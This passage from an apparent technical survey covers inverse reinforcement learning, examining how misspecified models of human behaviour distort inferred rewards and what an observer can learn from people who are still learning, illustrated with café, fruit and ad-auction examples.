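The size of the error depends partly on what counts as an error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses a loose test and a strict one. An inferred reward function passes the loose test if it has the same best policies as the true one, and the strict test if it ranks all policies in the same order. The strict test matters when the best policy isn't available.

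They prove that a Boltzmann observer with unlimited data passes the loose test as long as the person, in every situation, takes the truly best action more often than any other. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The Boltzmann model still passes the strict test if its β is wrong, but not if it has any other error. The model of optimal choice fails both tests if it is wrong in any way.

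*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function. That is fair for the strict test, but the loose test allows a lot of human error, though learners find it harder to pass. A woman who settles on the better café will eventually pass, but a beginner who hasn't yet found it fails, and a person locked in to the worse café fails permanently. In a task with many situations, failing in one is enough to lose the guarantee.

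The proofs also assume a stationary person. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate keep that assumption but replace the pass-or-fail tests with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is about 0.5 for unrelated reward functions and for almost all pairs.

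By this measure, even the smallest error about how much a person discounts the future can produce a distance of about 0.5. Suppose a person values tomorrow's points at 0.90 of today's, and the observer assumes 0.91. A reward function could then include what she really cares about plus a loan that gives her 1,000 points today and takes away 1,098.90 tomorrow. At the observer's rate the two amounts cancel, because 0.91 × 1,098.90 = 1,000. Adding the loan therefore changes none of the observer's predictions, and no amount of data can provide evidence against it. At her own rate, however, the loan is worth 11 points. If her real preferences are worth a point or two, an assistant that planned with this reward function at her real discount rate would mostly pursue loans rather than what she cares about.

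The same thing happens with errors about what actions lead to, the part of the theory closest to the case of learners. An observer makes this error if it assumes that the commuter from earlier knows about the bridge. Skalse and Abate prove that no error of this kind is small enough to be safe in general.

They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 who prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 chooses tea 50.1% of the time. If she preferred coffee by the same amount, she would choose tea 49.9% of the time. Mixing up these two people would do little harm if the observer knew that the preference was weak, but it can't know that without β, which the record doesn't reveal.

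In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a similar result for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, except that she is strongly drawn to the precise actions in the record. The inferred reward parameters can then be wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible distance. They consider such a person unlikely, because she would have to overrate the recorded actions but not the ones right next to them.

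These are all worst cases, because under Skalse and Abate's definition one badly matched pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail, however well it does on the rest. They suggest that narrowing the set of candidate reward functions could remove some of the failures. For example, an engineer who lets the observer give points only for minutes on the road and views of the sea has ruled out the loan.

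### When the error stays bounded

Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. It measures the mismatch between the person and the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)], with the sum running over all actions a

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and q(a) is how often the model predicts that someone with her true preferences would take it. The divergence is 0 when the two agree. The theorem is then:

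average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail even on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is the best choice when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best.

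Under these conditions, improving the model of the person reliably lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to people who have false beliefs about what their actions do and people who discount the future too heavily. In both cases, the limit shrinks in proportion to the person's bias. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even tiny errors of either kind can be disastrous, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that made the loan example possible.

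Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They also point out that a small error in the parameters doesn't guarantee a good reward function, because if all the rewards are close to zero, a reward function is close to its exact opposite.

A bound proportional to the mismatch can also be too loose to be useful. For false beliefs, the multiplier on the person's error is 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount rate. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 25,000, before multiplying by 2/c.

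A learner's behavior can also be far from what the model predicts. In the earlier choice between K and U, U is better by 0.2. If a person has β = 5 and the observer assumes 4, the KL divergence is about 0.004. For the woman who gave up on U after one try and then chose K 99 times, it is about 1.25, or roughly 300 times as much. Even if the theorem's conditions held for her, the formula would allow an error of 1.2 in a gap that can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

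Some errors are harmless only with plenty of data. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but they assume unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues tested observers on five pieces of feedback and found that assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. To see why, suppose an observer thinks that either U or K is better by 0.2, and that both are equally likely. Each time the person picks K, the odds in favour of K grow by a factor of e^(0.2β). After ten such choices they are about 7 to 1 if the observer assumes β = 1, and 22,000 to 1 if it assumes β = 5. If U is actually better, assuming a low β makes the observer less confident in the wrong answer but doesn't correct it.

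Two results from late 2026 add cases in which the error stays limited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward function close to her true one. Misjudging her β is one way to get a small mismatch between the two, and her shortfall then grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to a quarter. A learner's mismatch may not stay small, because her behaviour can fit one reward function in the first week and a very different one in the tenth.

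Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, do cover learners, but their observer tries to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms, which may be false. They prove that the average error stays small if the learner forms beliefs and turns them into choices in nearly the way the observer assumes. In simulations with four arms, the error was limited when the observer used a slightly wrong formula for the learner's choices, although the observer was given the learner's exact choice probabilities.

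The guarantee covers only the rounds in which the learner still tries the alternatives fairly often, because the same error in a choice probability changes the estimated gap more when that probability is near 0 or 1. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 5, mistaking a 50% chance of choosing an arm for 50.9% changes the observer's estimate of the gap by 0.007, while mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes it by 0.46. An observer with a good model of learning can therefore recover beliefs most reliably from the early choices that most misled Giles and Chan's stationary observer.

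### Beginners at Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues also tested an unskilled player directly, using a version of Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. They trained a program to play, stopped the training at various points, and had the observer treat each partly trained version as fully trained. The observer's error was larger for versions with less training, but it grew less than in proportion to the mismatch in behaviour. They saw none of the sudden failures that the worst-case theorems allow.

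This result is more encouraging for observing people who are bad at a task than for observing people who are still learning it, because each half-trained program stayed the same while the observer watched.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people, who misjudged gravity much as Reddy and colleagues' players had. The closer the observer's model came to how these people played, the smaller its error about where they wanted to land. But the researchers combined all ten players' games into a single fixed policy, which averaged away any improvement between a player's first game and last.

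## Can watching someone improve reveal more than watching an expert?

Someone who has known both cafés for years and always eats at the better one goes to the Anchor every day. Her lunches there average 0.7, but she would make the same choices whether lunches at the Bell averaged 0.69 or 0.1. Guo and colleagues point out that an optimal person's choices show only that the other options are worse, not how much worse.

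Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity. Suppose a reward function gives a driver 10 extra points for reaching a roundabout and takes away 10 when she leaves. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the two amounts cancel and her best route stays the same. Researchers call this shaping. It adds f(s) − γ × (expected f(s′)) to the reward, where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount rate and f can be any function.

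An expert who makes Boltzmann mistakes reveals a little more, because an observer that knows β can work out how much better one café is from how often she picks the wrong one. A learner's record also shows when she changed her mind. If she gives up on the Bell after three lunches, it was probably much worse than the Anchor, and if she takes two hundred, the two were probably about equally good.

### Apples and bananas

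Giles and Chan illustrate this with a person who acts twice, each time choosing action A or B. Action A usually produces an apple and B usually produces a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer sees each action and the resulting fruit, and tries to infer which fruit the person prefers.

When ε is 0.5, each action produces each fruit half the time. An expert knows this and has no reason to favour either action, so her choices look the same whichever fruit she likes. A beginner, who doesn't know this, starts by estimating the value of both actions at zero, picks one at random and revises her estimate of it according to the fruit she gets. After getting an apple, she will probably repeat the action if she likes apples and switch if she prefers bananas.

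Suppose her preferred fruit is worth 1 point and the other −1, β is 2, and she takes the value of her first fruit as her new estimate. She then repeats her action 88% of the time if she liked the fruit and 12% of the time if she didn't. If an observer sees her repeat an action after getting an apple, the odds that she prefers apples are 7.4 to 1. These odds are the same for any ε because she is reacting to the fruit she got.

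The expert's choices depend on ε. At ε = 0.4, she picks the action that favours her preferred fruit 69% of the time, so two matching choices give odds of only 5 to 1 on which fruit she prefers. At ε = 0, a single choice gives odds of 55 to 1. The expert therefore reveals more than the learner when actions reliably lead to outcomes, but less when they don't.

At ε = 0.5, the observer benefits from the learner's mistake. The learner treats the fruit as a result of her action when it was pure luck. If she had known that, she would have had no reason to repeat the action or to switch.

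Giles and Chan also built a task with four possible reward functions that differed only by shaping. A Boltzmann expert behaves identically under all four, so after 500 attempts the observer had learned nothing about which was right. When it watched a learner with β = 5 instead, it became almost certain of the right one. The learner starts from zero and comes across the extra points one at a time, so a bonus that would later cancel out still affects her early behavior.

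In less contrived tasks, the results were mixed. On the 5 × 5 grid, the learner revealed more than the expert at β = 2 and less at β = 10. In randomly generated tasks with three to six situations, the learner revealed less than the expert in a single attempt but more over 200 attempts, usually overtaking the expert within the first 30. Giles and Chan's explanation is that an expert's attempts all give information about the same thing, the best behaviour, while a learner's give less precise information about many things, because each change in her behaviour reflects what she thought of the last thing that happened.

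### How much exploring does the observer need?

In Giles and Chan's tasks, the observer sees the outcomes. Guo and colleagues study a harder case, in which the observer sees only which arms a bandit learner chooses and has to estimate each arm's average payoff. Adding the same amount to every arm's payoff would leave the choices unchanged, so the researchers give the observer the best arm's average payoff without identifying the arm.

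They prove a limit on how well any method can do. It applies when payoffs are 0 or 1 and the averages lie between 1/4 and 3/4:

average error for a worse arm ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√E[n], 1)

E[n] is the expected number of times the learner tries that arm. More exactly, every such bandit can be paired with a second one so that any method must have at least this much error on one of the two.

The limit comes from what the learner can know, because her choices depend on an arm's quality only through the payoffs she has had from it. After she has pulled the arm n times, even an observer that could see those payoffs would have only n of them to average, and the error of an average shrinks as 1/√n.

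Suppose each lunch at the Bell is either good or bad. If the woman is expected to go there 10 times in her first 100 days, no method can guarantee an average error below 0.02. If she is expected to go 100 times in 10,000 days, the limit is 0.006. To halve the limit, she would have to eat at the Bell, the worse café, four times as often. In practice, an observer's error will be larger than these limits, since even averaging 100 such lunches directly leaves a typical error of about 0.05.

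With two arms, the learner's expected regret is the gap between them multiplied by E[n], so the limit is proportional to √(gap / regret). The less she loses while learning, the less an observer can find out about the arm she avoids. The number of times the most efficient learners try a bad arm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so extending the record from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the number of tries and lowers the limit by just 29%.

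Exploration alone isn't enough either. An "explore-then-commit" learner picks at random for a fixed period, then sticks with whichever arm did best. Over 1,000 days, she might pick at random for the first 100. With a suitable trial period she is a no-regret learner, but she sets its length before she knows anything about the cafés. Her record shows which café she preferred after the trial, but would look the same whether the gap was 0.04 or 0.4.

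The observer needs a learner whose exploring depends on what she finds. One standard rule, successive elimination, tries every arm in turn and drops an arm once its average is more than 2C below the leader's. In the usual version, the margin C is

C = √(2 ln T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often she has tried each arm so far. The observer can't see her averages, but it can see when she dropped an arm and calculate C at that moment. The gap must have been about 2C. If T is 10,000 and she drops the Bell after 1,842 lunches at each café, C is 0.1 and the gap is about 0.2. If she drops it after 461, the gap is about 0.4.

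Guo and colleagues do something similar for "upper confidence bound" learners, who choose the arm with the highest total of its average plus a margin, which is larger for arms they have tried less. When such a learner switches from the Bell to the Anchor for the last time, the two arms' totals are nearly equal, so the difference between their averages is close in size to the difference between their margins. The observer can calculate the margins by counting how often the learner has tried each arm. For both rules, the error shrinks almost as fast as the limit allows.

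The observer must know which rule the learner follows. If it knows the rule but not the size of the margins, it can still infer, for example, that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another is. If it ignores the details of the rule and uses only the number of tries, a longer record doesn't reduce its error.

These requirements suit one of Guo and colleagues' own applications, in which a program tests ways of charging a battery to find the one that makes it last longest. From the order of the tests, their observer estimated the battery life under the methods that the program rejected, even with 20 methods to compare. Engineers know which program they ran, but nobody knows what procedure a person follows when choosing lunch. It is unlikely to be successive elimination, which is too slow. At 240 lunches a year, the woman who drops the Bell after 1,842 lunches at each café would take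 about 15 years to do so.

### Recovering what the learner believes

Guo and colleagues want the true averages. Petriconi and colleagues instead try to recover the learner's current estimate of the gap between two arms, which is what drives her choices. They study learners who choose at random but favour the arms that seem likeliest to be best. The probability of choosing arm a is

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

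Here μ(a) is her estimate of the arm's average and σ(a) is how uncertain she is about it. v is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer runs this backwards. It finds the z(a) at which the curve v has height q(a), and then

believed gap = z(best) × σ(best) − z(a) × σ(a)

where "best" means the arm she chooses most often over the whole record. The unknown κ cancels out. In the setting that Petriconi and colleagues analyse, with normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs, her uncertainty depends on how often she has tried each arm but not on what she got. The observer can therefore calculate it without seeing any payoffs, provided that it knows how uncertain she was at the start and how much payoffs vary.

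Suppose the woman has been to the Anchor 10 times and the Bell 3 times, and her initial uncertainty and the variation between lunches both have a standard deviation of 1. Her uncertainty is now 0.30 for the Anchor and 0.50 for the Bell. If she has a 70% chance of choosing the Anchor today and v is the normal curve, then z is 0.52 for the Anchor and −0.52 for the Bell. She believes the gap is 0.52 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.50, or about 0.42, though the true gap may be 0.2.

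The observer can't infer the 70% from a single choice. Petriconi and colleagues' main solution is to watch a learner who revises her beliefs only between batches of choices, and count how often she picks each arm within a batch. Their simulations use batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. By their formula, with four arms and 40 batches of 500, the observer can be 95% sure that all its estimated probabilities are within about 9 percentage points of the truth. Longer batches give better estimates, but the learner then revises her beliefs less often. Petriconi and colleagues also tried counting over the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who never stops revising, but they have no guarantee of accuracy for that method.

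Recovery becomes unstable as the learner settles because the ends of the S-shaped curve are almost flat, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 greatly changes the estimated gap. Petriconi and colleagues therefore estimate the gap only in rounds where she picks an arm other than her favourite, and both had a reasonable chance of being chosen. In their simulations, the share of such rounds rises while the learner is comparing arms and falls towards zero once she has made up her mind. They argue that no method could avoid this, since her choices don't contain the information.

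Knowing what a learner believes is most useful to an observer with better information than she has, such as a route planner with a timetable.

### From one policy to the next

In a bandit, one choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, drop that restriction. They imagine Bob, who speaks only French, watching his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob wants to work out the game's aim from how Alice improves, and then play better than either of them.

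Their method assumes that Alice improves in a particular way, called soft policy improvement, and then reverses it:

1. Alice has a policy π₁. For each action a in each situation s, she works out Q(s, a), the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and then carries on as before. The total includes a bonus for keeping her choices varied, and a number α sets the size of the bonus.
2. She adopts a new policy π₂, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, except that Q assumes she will go on playing the old way afterwards.
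3. The observer takes logarithms. In any situation, α ln π₂(a | s) equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action.
4. Q consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Since the observer knows both policies, it can calculate the second part up to shaping and subtract it.

What remains is the reward:

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ × E[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))]

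The KL divergence, the measure of mismatch from the previous section, compares Alice's old and new choices in the next situation s′, and E averages over where the action may lead. The first term gives more points to actions she now favours. The second corrects for step 1, in which she judged each next situation by how she used to play there. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ differs from the true reward function only by shaping, so both have the same best policy.

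In a test of the formula on a small grid, the learner began by moving at random, which scored −19.7. One improvement to its policy raised its score to 0.72. The observer, which knew both policies exactly, recovered a reward function and found the best policy for it. That policy scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

So an observer can learn to play perfectly from a mediocre player, but it would do equally well with a Boltzmann expert if it knew her policy exactly. An expert's policy no longer changes, so π₁ and π₂ are the same, the KL term is zero, and r̄ is just α ln π₂, which also gives the reward function up to shaping. However, the observer would have to wait for the player to become an expert.

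Watching more improvements doesn't identify the shaping either. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping never affects a soft policy improvement, so Alice would take the same steps under all the remaining reward functions. Giles and Chan's learner did distinguish between such functions, because she discovered rewards by trial and error. Alice, in step 1, correctly values every action, including those she has never tried. She improves only by thinking further ahead, so if she faced a one-off choice between two cafés, she would be an expert after a single step.

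Jacq and colleagues then made the test more realistic. The observer saw 1,000 moves after each policy change instead of the policy itself, and assumed α was 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. They also tried learners that improved in other ways, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement, as the formula assumes | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
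| Soft value iteration, a related planning method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning, which learns by trial and error | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Steps of random size towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners but worse than the Q-learner, the only one that had to discover the rewards for itself. The scores in that row vary by about 0.8 either way, so the gap could be due to chance. Even so, the test gives no evidence that the observer can do better than a trial-and-error learner in this grid.

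In three of four simulated robot tasks, the observer clearly outperformed the last policy it had seen. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, where the observer ended up worse than the learner had been at the start of the record. Jacq and colleagues suspect that because the robot spends much of its early training on the ground, the observer inferred that lying there was rewarding. If so, it made the same mistake as an observer that infers a beginner at Lunar Lander doesn't mind crashing.

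### Following the direction of change

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes and don't improve at every step. In their example, a driver learning a new circuit shows an observer what to avoid by getting into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter. Their method, LOGEL, doesn't need each policy to be better than the last. It assumes that the learner's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and that she changes them along the gradient, the direction that would increase her expected reward fastest.

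LOGEL also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer knows about, such as minutes on the road and views of the sea. Only the weights, ω, are unknown. The change in θ at step t should then be

Δₜ = ηₜ × Gₜ × ω

where ηₜ is the size of the step, and Gₜ is a table of how much each feature would increase if she raised each number in θ slightly. LOGEL chooses the weights that come closest to explaining all her changes, by least squares:

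minimise Σ ‖Δₜ − ηₜ Gₜ ω‖²

Suppose two numbers control a driver's policy. Per unit, raising the first adds two minutes and one sea view to her trips, and raising the second saves four minutes. Her step size is 0.1, and the observer sees her raise the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. If m is the value of a minute and v the value of a view, then

0.3 = 0.1 × (2m + v) and 0.4 = 0.1 × (−4m)

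so m is −1 and v is 5. One change of policy has revealed that she would spend up to five minutes on a sea view. Once she stops changing, Δ is zero and the method has nothing to work with, because weights of zero then fit perfectly.

An observer usually can't see θ, but LOGEL can also work from recorded moves. It fits a policy to the moves from each stage and uses the same moves to estimate Gₜ. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights. If the step sizes are unknown, it can recover only the relative weights, because doubling every weight and halving every step size would predict the same changes.

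Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on a grid with five kinds of region. LOGEL recovered the weights from four types of learner, although only one explicitly followed the gradient. The older method failed on the gradient-following learner and needed more steps for two of the others. LOGEL also found a good reward function for Hopper, but Ramponi and colleagues had given it the features to use, which were how far the robot moved and how much effort it used, whereas the older method had to fit a neural network. They also left out the first ten steps of learning as too noisy, so this test doesn't show that LOGEL can learn from a complete beginner.

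*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumption that the learner follows the gradient, but uses a neural network for the reward function so that nobody has to choose the features. The observer sees only the situations the learner was in and the actions it took. Since one attempt contains too few actions to estimate a policy, the observer fits one policy to each bundle of 15 consecutive attempts. It then trains the reward network to explain how the policy changes from each bundle to the next.

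They tested this on a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 attempts. A new policy trained on the recovered rewards scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the 57.5 scored by a policy trained on the true rewards. The score fell to 46.9 when the observer assumed a much larger network than the learner had. With only the first 750 attempts, the observer could recover the rough shape of the reward function. Its estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited.

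*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* also deals with gradient learners, but its observer sees their successive parameter estimates directly. That may be realistic for a computer program, but people don't have parameters that anyone can observe.

### Would these methods work on people?

None of these researchers tested their methods on human learners. In simulations, they could choose the learning rule and tell the observer as much about it as they liked. The table lists what each method requires the observer to know about the learner and gives an example of how a person might not fit that description.

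| Method | What the observer must know about the learning | What a person might do |
|---|---|---|
| Giles and Chan | The starting estimates, β and the formula for revising estimates | Begin with opinions, or put an outcome down to luck |
| Guo and colleagues | The rule for choosing arms, and its margins if relative gaps aren't enough | Drop an option on a whim |
| Petriconi and colleagues | The choice probabilities, the initial uncertainty, how much payoffs vary and roughly how beliefs become choices | Change her mind before the observer has counted enough choices |
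| Jacq and colleagues | That each new policy is a soft improvement on the last, and roughly the value of α | Get worse for a while |
| Ramponi and colleagues | That changes follow the gradient, and what kind of policy she has | Copy a friend's strategy wholesale |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | That changes follow the gradient, in small steps of known size | Improve overnight after a good tip |

Setbacks are the most obvious problem. A pianist who changes her fingering may play worse for two weeks before she plays better. The first term in Jacq and colleagues' formula gives more points to whatever she now does more often, so an observer who applied it to those two weeks would conclude that she wants to play wrong notes.

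LOGEL allows for a learner who follows the gradient and does worse because she takes too large a step, but not for a driver who is tired and slips back into last week's habits. If the driver lowers her two numbers by 0.3 and 0.4 instead of raising them, that week alone implies that she enjoys minutes on the road and dislikes the sea. A longer record limits the damage when LOGEL estimates the step sizes itself. Because it doesn't allow negative steps, it gives a step in the wrong direction the smallest permitted size, so that step has little influence on the weights. But this works only if she usually moves in the right direction. It wouldn't help with someone who drove the coast road once in fog and has avoided it more and more since, because she is moving steadily in the wrong direction.

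Sudden improvement is also a problem, particularly for Sivakumar and colleagues' method. If a commuter hears about a shortcut halfway through a bundle, the observer fits one policy to behavior that came from two. Their theory limits the error from bundling only for a learner who changes very slowly. With the bundle size and discount rate from their experiment, the limit is meaningless unless the learner's choice probabilities shift by less than about 0.002 percentage points per attempt. The method still worked in the experiment, so it must be able to handle faster change than the theory covers, but nobody has shown that it works when learners change as quickly as people do.

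People also choose partly at random. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but leave learners who do so to future work. Petriconi and colleagues' method handles random choices, but its main guarantee applies only if a person makes hundreds of such choices without learning anything in between.

Some errors in the assumed rule do little harm. Giles and Chan's observer tolerated a wrong value of λ, and they suspect that a wrong β would affect an observer of a learner less than an observer of an expert. LOGEL recovered the right weights from learners that didn't follow the gradient explicitly. But all the learners in these tests eventually come to favour whatever gives the most reward, and a person may not react to a reward by seeking more of it. Someone who loves apples may want a change after eating one, and if she then switches actions, the observer in the fruit example will conclude, at odds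 of 7.4 to 1, that she prefers bananas.

The observer therefore has to interpret a change in behaviour just as it does a settled habit, and can be just as wrong. It could assume less about how a person learns, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if it knows only that she is a no-regret learner, it can't in general recover the sizes of her rewards. Instead, it could use data on people's behaviour to estimate how they learn.

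## What can be inferred from weaker assumptions about learning?

Methods such as that of Sivakumar and colleagues depend on knowing how a person learns, but an observer rarely knows this. It might be safer to assume only that the person does fairly well over time, however they learn. Economists made this assumption about advertisers roughly a decade ago, and computer scientists have since studied how much can be inferred from it.

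### What is a click worth?

Search engine companies sell advertising space in automatic auctions. An advertiser bids an amount per click and pays only when someone clicks. Higher bids tend to win more prominent positions. The company sees her bids but doesn't know what a click is worth to her. Economists usually estimated this value by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bid is the best reply to the others' bids. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) thought this assumption unrealistic because advertisers constantly launch, change and drop ads. They assumed only that advertisers have low regret.

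Regret here compares an advertiser's bids with the best single bid that she could have kept throughout, judged in hindsight. If v is the value of a click and ε is the most regret she can have, then

v × (extra clicks from bid b′) ≤ (extra cost of bid b′) + ε, for every alternative bid b′

The search engine can calculate the extra clicks and the extra cost by rerunning the auctions with b′ in place of her bids. That leaves only v and ε unknown. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of pairs (v, ε) that satisfy the condition the rationalizable set.

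Suppose an advertiser's bids over a week brought her 100 clicks and cost £60. A higher fixed bid would have brought 140 clicks for £100, and a lower one 60 clicks for £30. If she has no regret, the 40 extra clicks can't have been worth more than the extra £40, so a click is worth at most £1. The 40 clicks she would have lost by bidding less must have been worth at least the £30 she would have saved, so a click is worth at least 75p. If the observer allows for £4 of regret, the range widens to between 65p and £1.10.

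Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have brought its 140 clicks for only £80, a click can be worth at most 50p to her, but it must still be worth at least 75p, so she could have done better whatever a click is worth to her. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is £5, and the only value that then fits is 62.5p.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing. These advertisers often changed their bids, sometimes several times an hour, so they probably used software. For each ad, the researchers chose the value per click that implied the least regret relative to the earnings of the best fixed bid. About 30% of the ads in each account had almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning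 how to bid for those ads. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value, and slightly less for ads with more regret.

Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth, so the data couldn't show whether the 60% figure was right. The method also assumes the value stayed the same all week. For a few ads, the inferred value was below the average bid, and Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that a shock to the market may have changed the value partway through the week.

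Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the calculation relies on knowing what every other bid would have won and cost. The search engine has this information, but most observers of learners don't. For example, someone watching a woman choose between two cafés has no record of how lunch at the other café would have turned out.

### Testing the method on people

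In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the method's estimates because they had set the true values themselves. Their 120 participants played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Players were randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click and earned real money according to their final balance. Half the groups were told their values, while the others had to work them out from their earnings.

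The players learned, in that their regret fell over the session, but they never settled on fixed bids and changed them more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti treated the first half of the session as practice and estimated each player's value from the second half, so their test was on people who already had some experience.

Half the groups used an auction rule under which players do best by bidding their true value. In those groups, the regret method had a typical error of 23.4% of the true value, the same as the standard method of averaging a player's bids. The other groups used the rule that search engines commonly use, under which bidding less than a click is worth can be more profitable. There, the regret method's error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume some form of equilibrium, though only the larger difference was statistically significant. Assuming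 less about the players therefore didn't make the estimates worse, but none of the methods was very accurate.

The method failed mainly for players with low values. In the second half, players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half of what they could have earned. The low-value players bid too much, so the method overestimated what clicks were worth to them. Under the first auction rule, its error was around 40% for the lowest-value players and 13% for the highest.

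Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players kept trying to win because playing well meant ending up in the worst positions, which they found frustrating. The players' education or experience can't explain the difference, since the values were assigned at random. Most of them could have found out that their bids were too high, because the screen showed a result every second and a running balance. An observer who assumes low regret will again mistake an error that people keep making for a preference.

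Allowing for imperfect learning can fix part of the problem. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) take a weighted average of all possible values instead of picking the one with the least regret. Each value is weighted by exp(−λ × regret), so the weight falls as the implied regret rises, at a rate set by λ.

They illustrate it with an earlier experiment in which pairs of people played a simple game 200 times. One player chose Up or Down, and the other chose Left or Right. Down paid the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up paid x against Left and nothing against Right, and the task was to infer x. In one session, the first players chose Up 11% of the time, and their opponents chose Left 68% of the time.

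Among whole numbers, regret is lowest at x = 13. Lowering x makes Up a worse choice, but players rarely chose Up, so each point below 13 adds only 0.07 to their regret. If x were much higher, they would have missed out on a lot by mostly choosing Down, and each further point would add 0.61. People who make mistakes are therefore more likely to have faced a value below 13 than one well above it. With λ = 3, the weighted average of x is 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

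Weighting reduced the typical error from 3.3 points to 2.3 over all 108 sessions of the experiment. In the advertising experiment, under the rule that search engines use, it reduced the error from 8.0 coins to 5.1. It reduced the error for a wide range of λ, which matters because an observer has to choose λ without knowing the true values.

### Copying the latest choice

In an auction, the unknown is a single number. A person choosing between cafés may value each one differently, and the observer may know nothing about the options except which one she picked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what can be inferred from a no-regret learner's choices in this harder case.

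The answer is encouraging if the observer only needs to know which option is best. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T). An observer that always assumes her latest choice is the best option will lose at most

1 + f(T)

This holds because the observer makes the same choices as the learner, one round late. It therefore repeats her losses, and its first guess can lose it at most 1 more point. The woman who chose between the Anchor and the Bell lost 20 points over 10,000 days, so an observer copying her would lose at most 21. In a task with several situations, the observer copies her latest choice in each one and loses at most 1 extra point per situation.

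Low regret also makes it easy to tell which café is better. The café she visited most accounts for at least 5,000 of the 10,000 days. If it were worse than the other by more than 0.004 points per visit, those visits alone would have added more than 20 points of regret. The true gap is 0.2, so the café she visited most must be the better one.

But low regret doesn't reveal how much better it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. With two cafés, they are:

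| | Anchor | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0 |

Someone who goes to the Anchor every day has no regret under either reward function, because the Anchor is at least as good as the Bell in both. Her record is identical in both cases, so the observer has to give the same answer whichever is true. The safest answer is halfway between them, at 0.75 for the Anchor and 0.25 for the Bell, which is always wrong by 0.25 about each café. Watching her for longer doesn't reduce this error, so the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of days. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the same is true if the observer tries to predict how a Boltzmann-rational person with the same preferences would choose.

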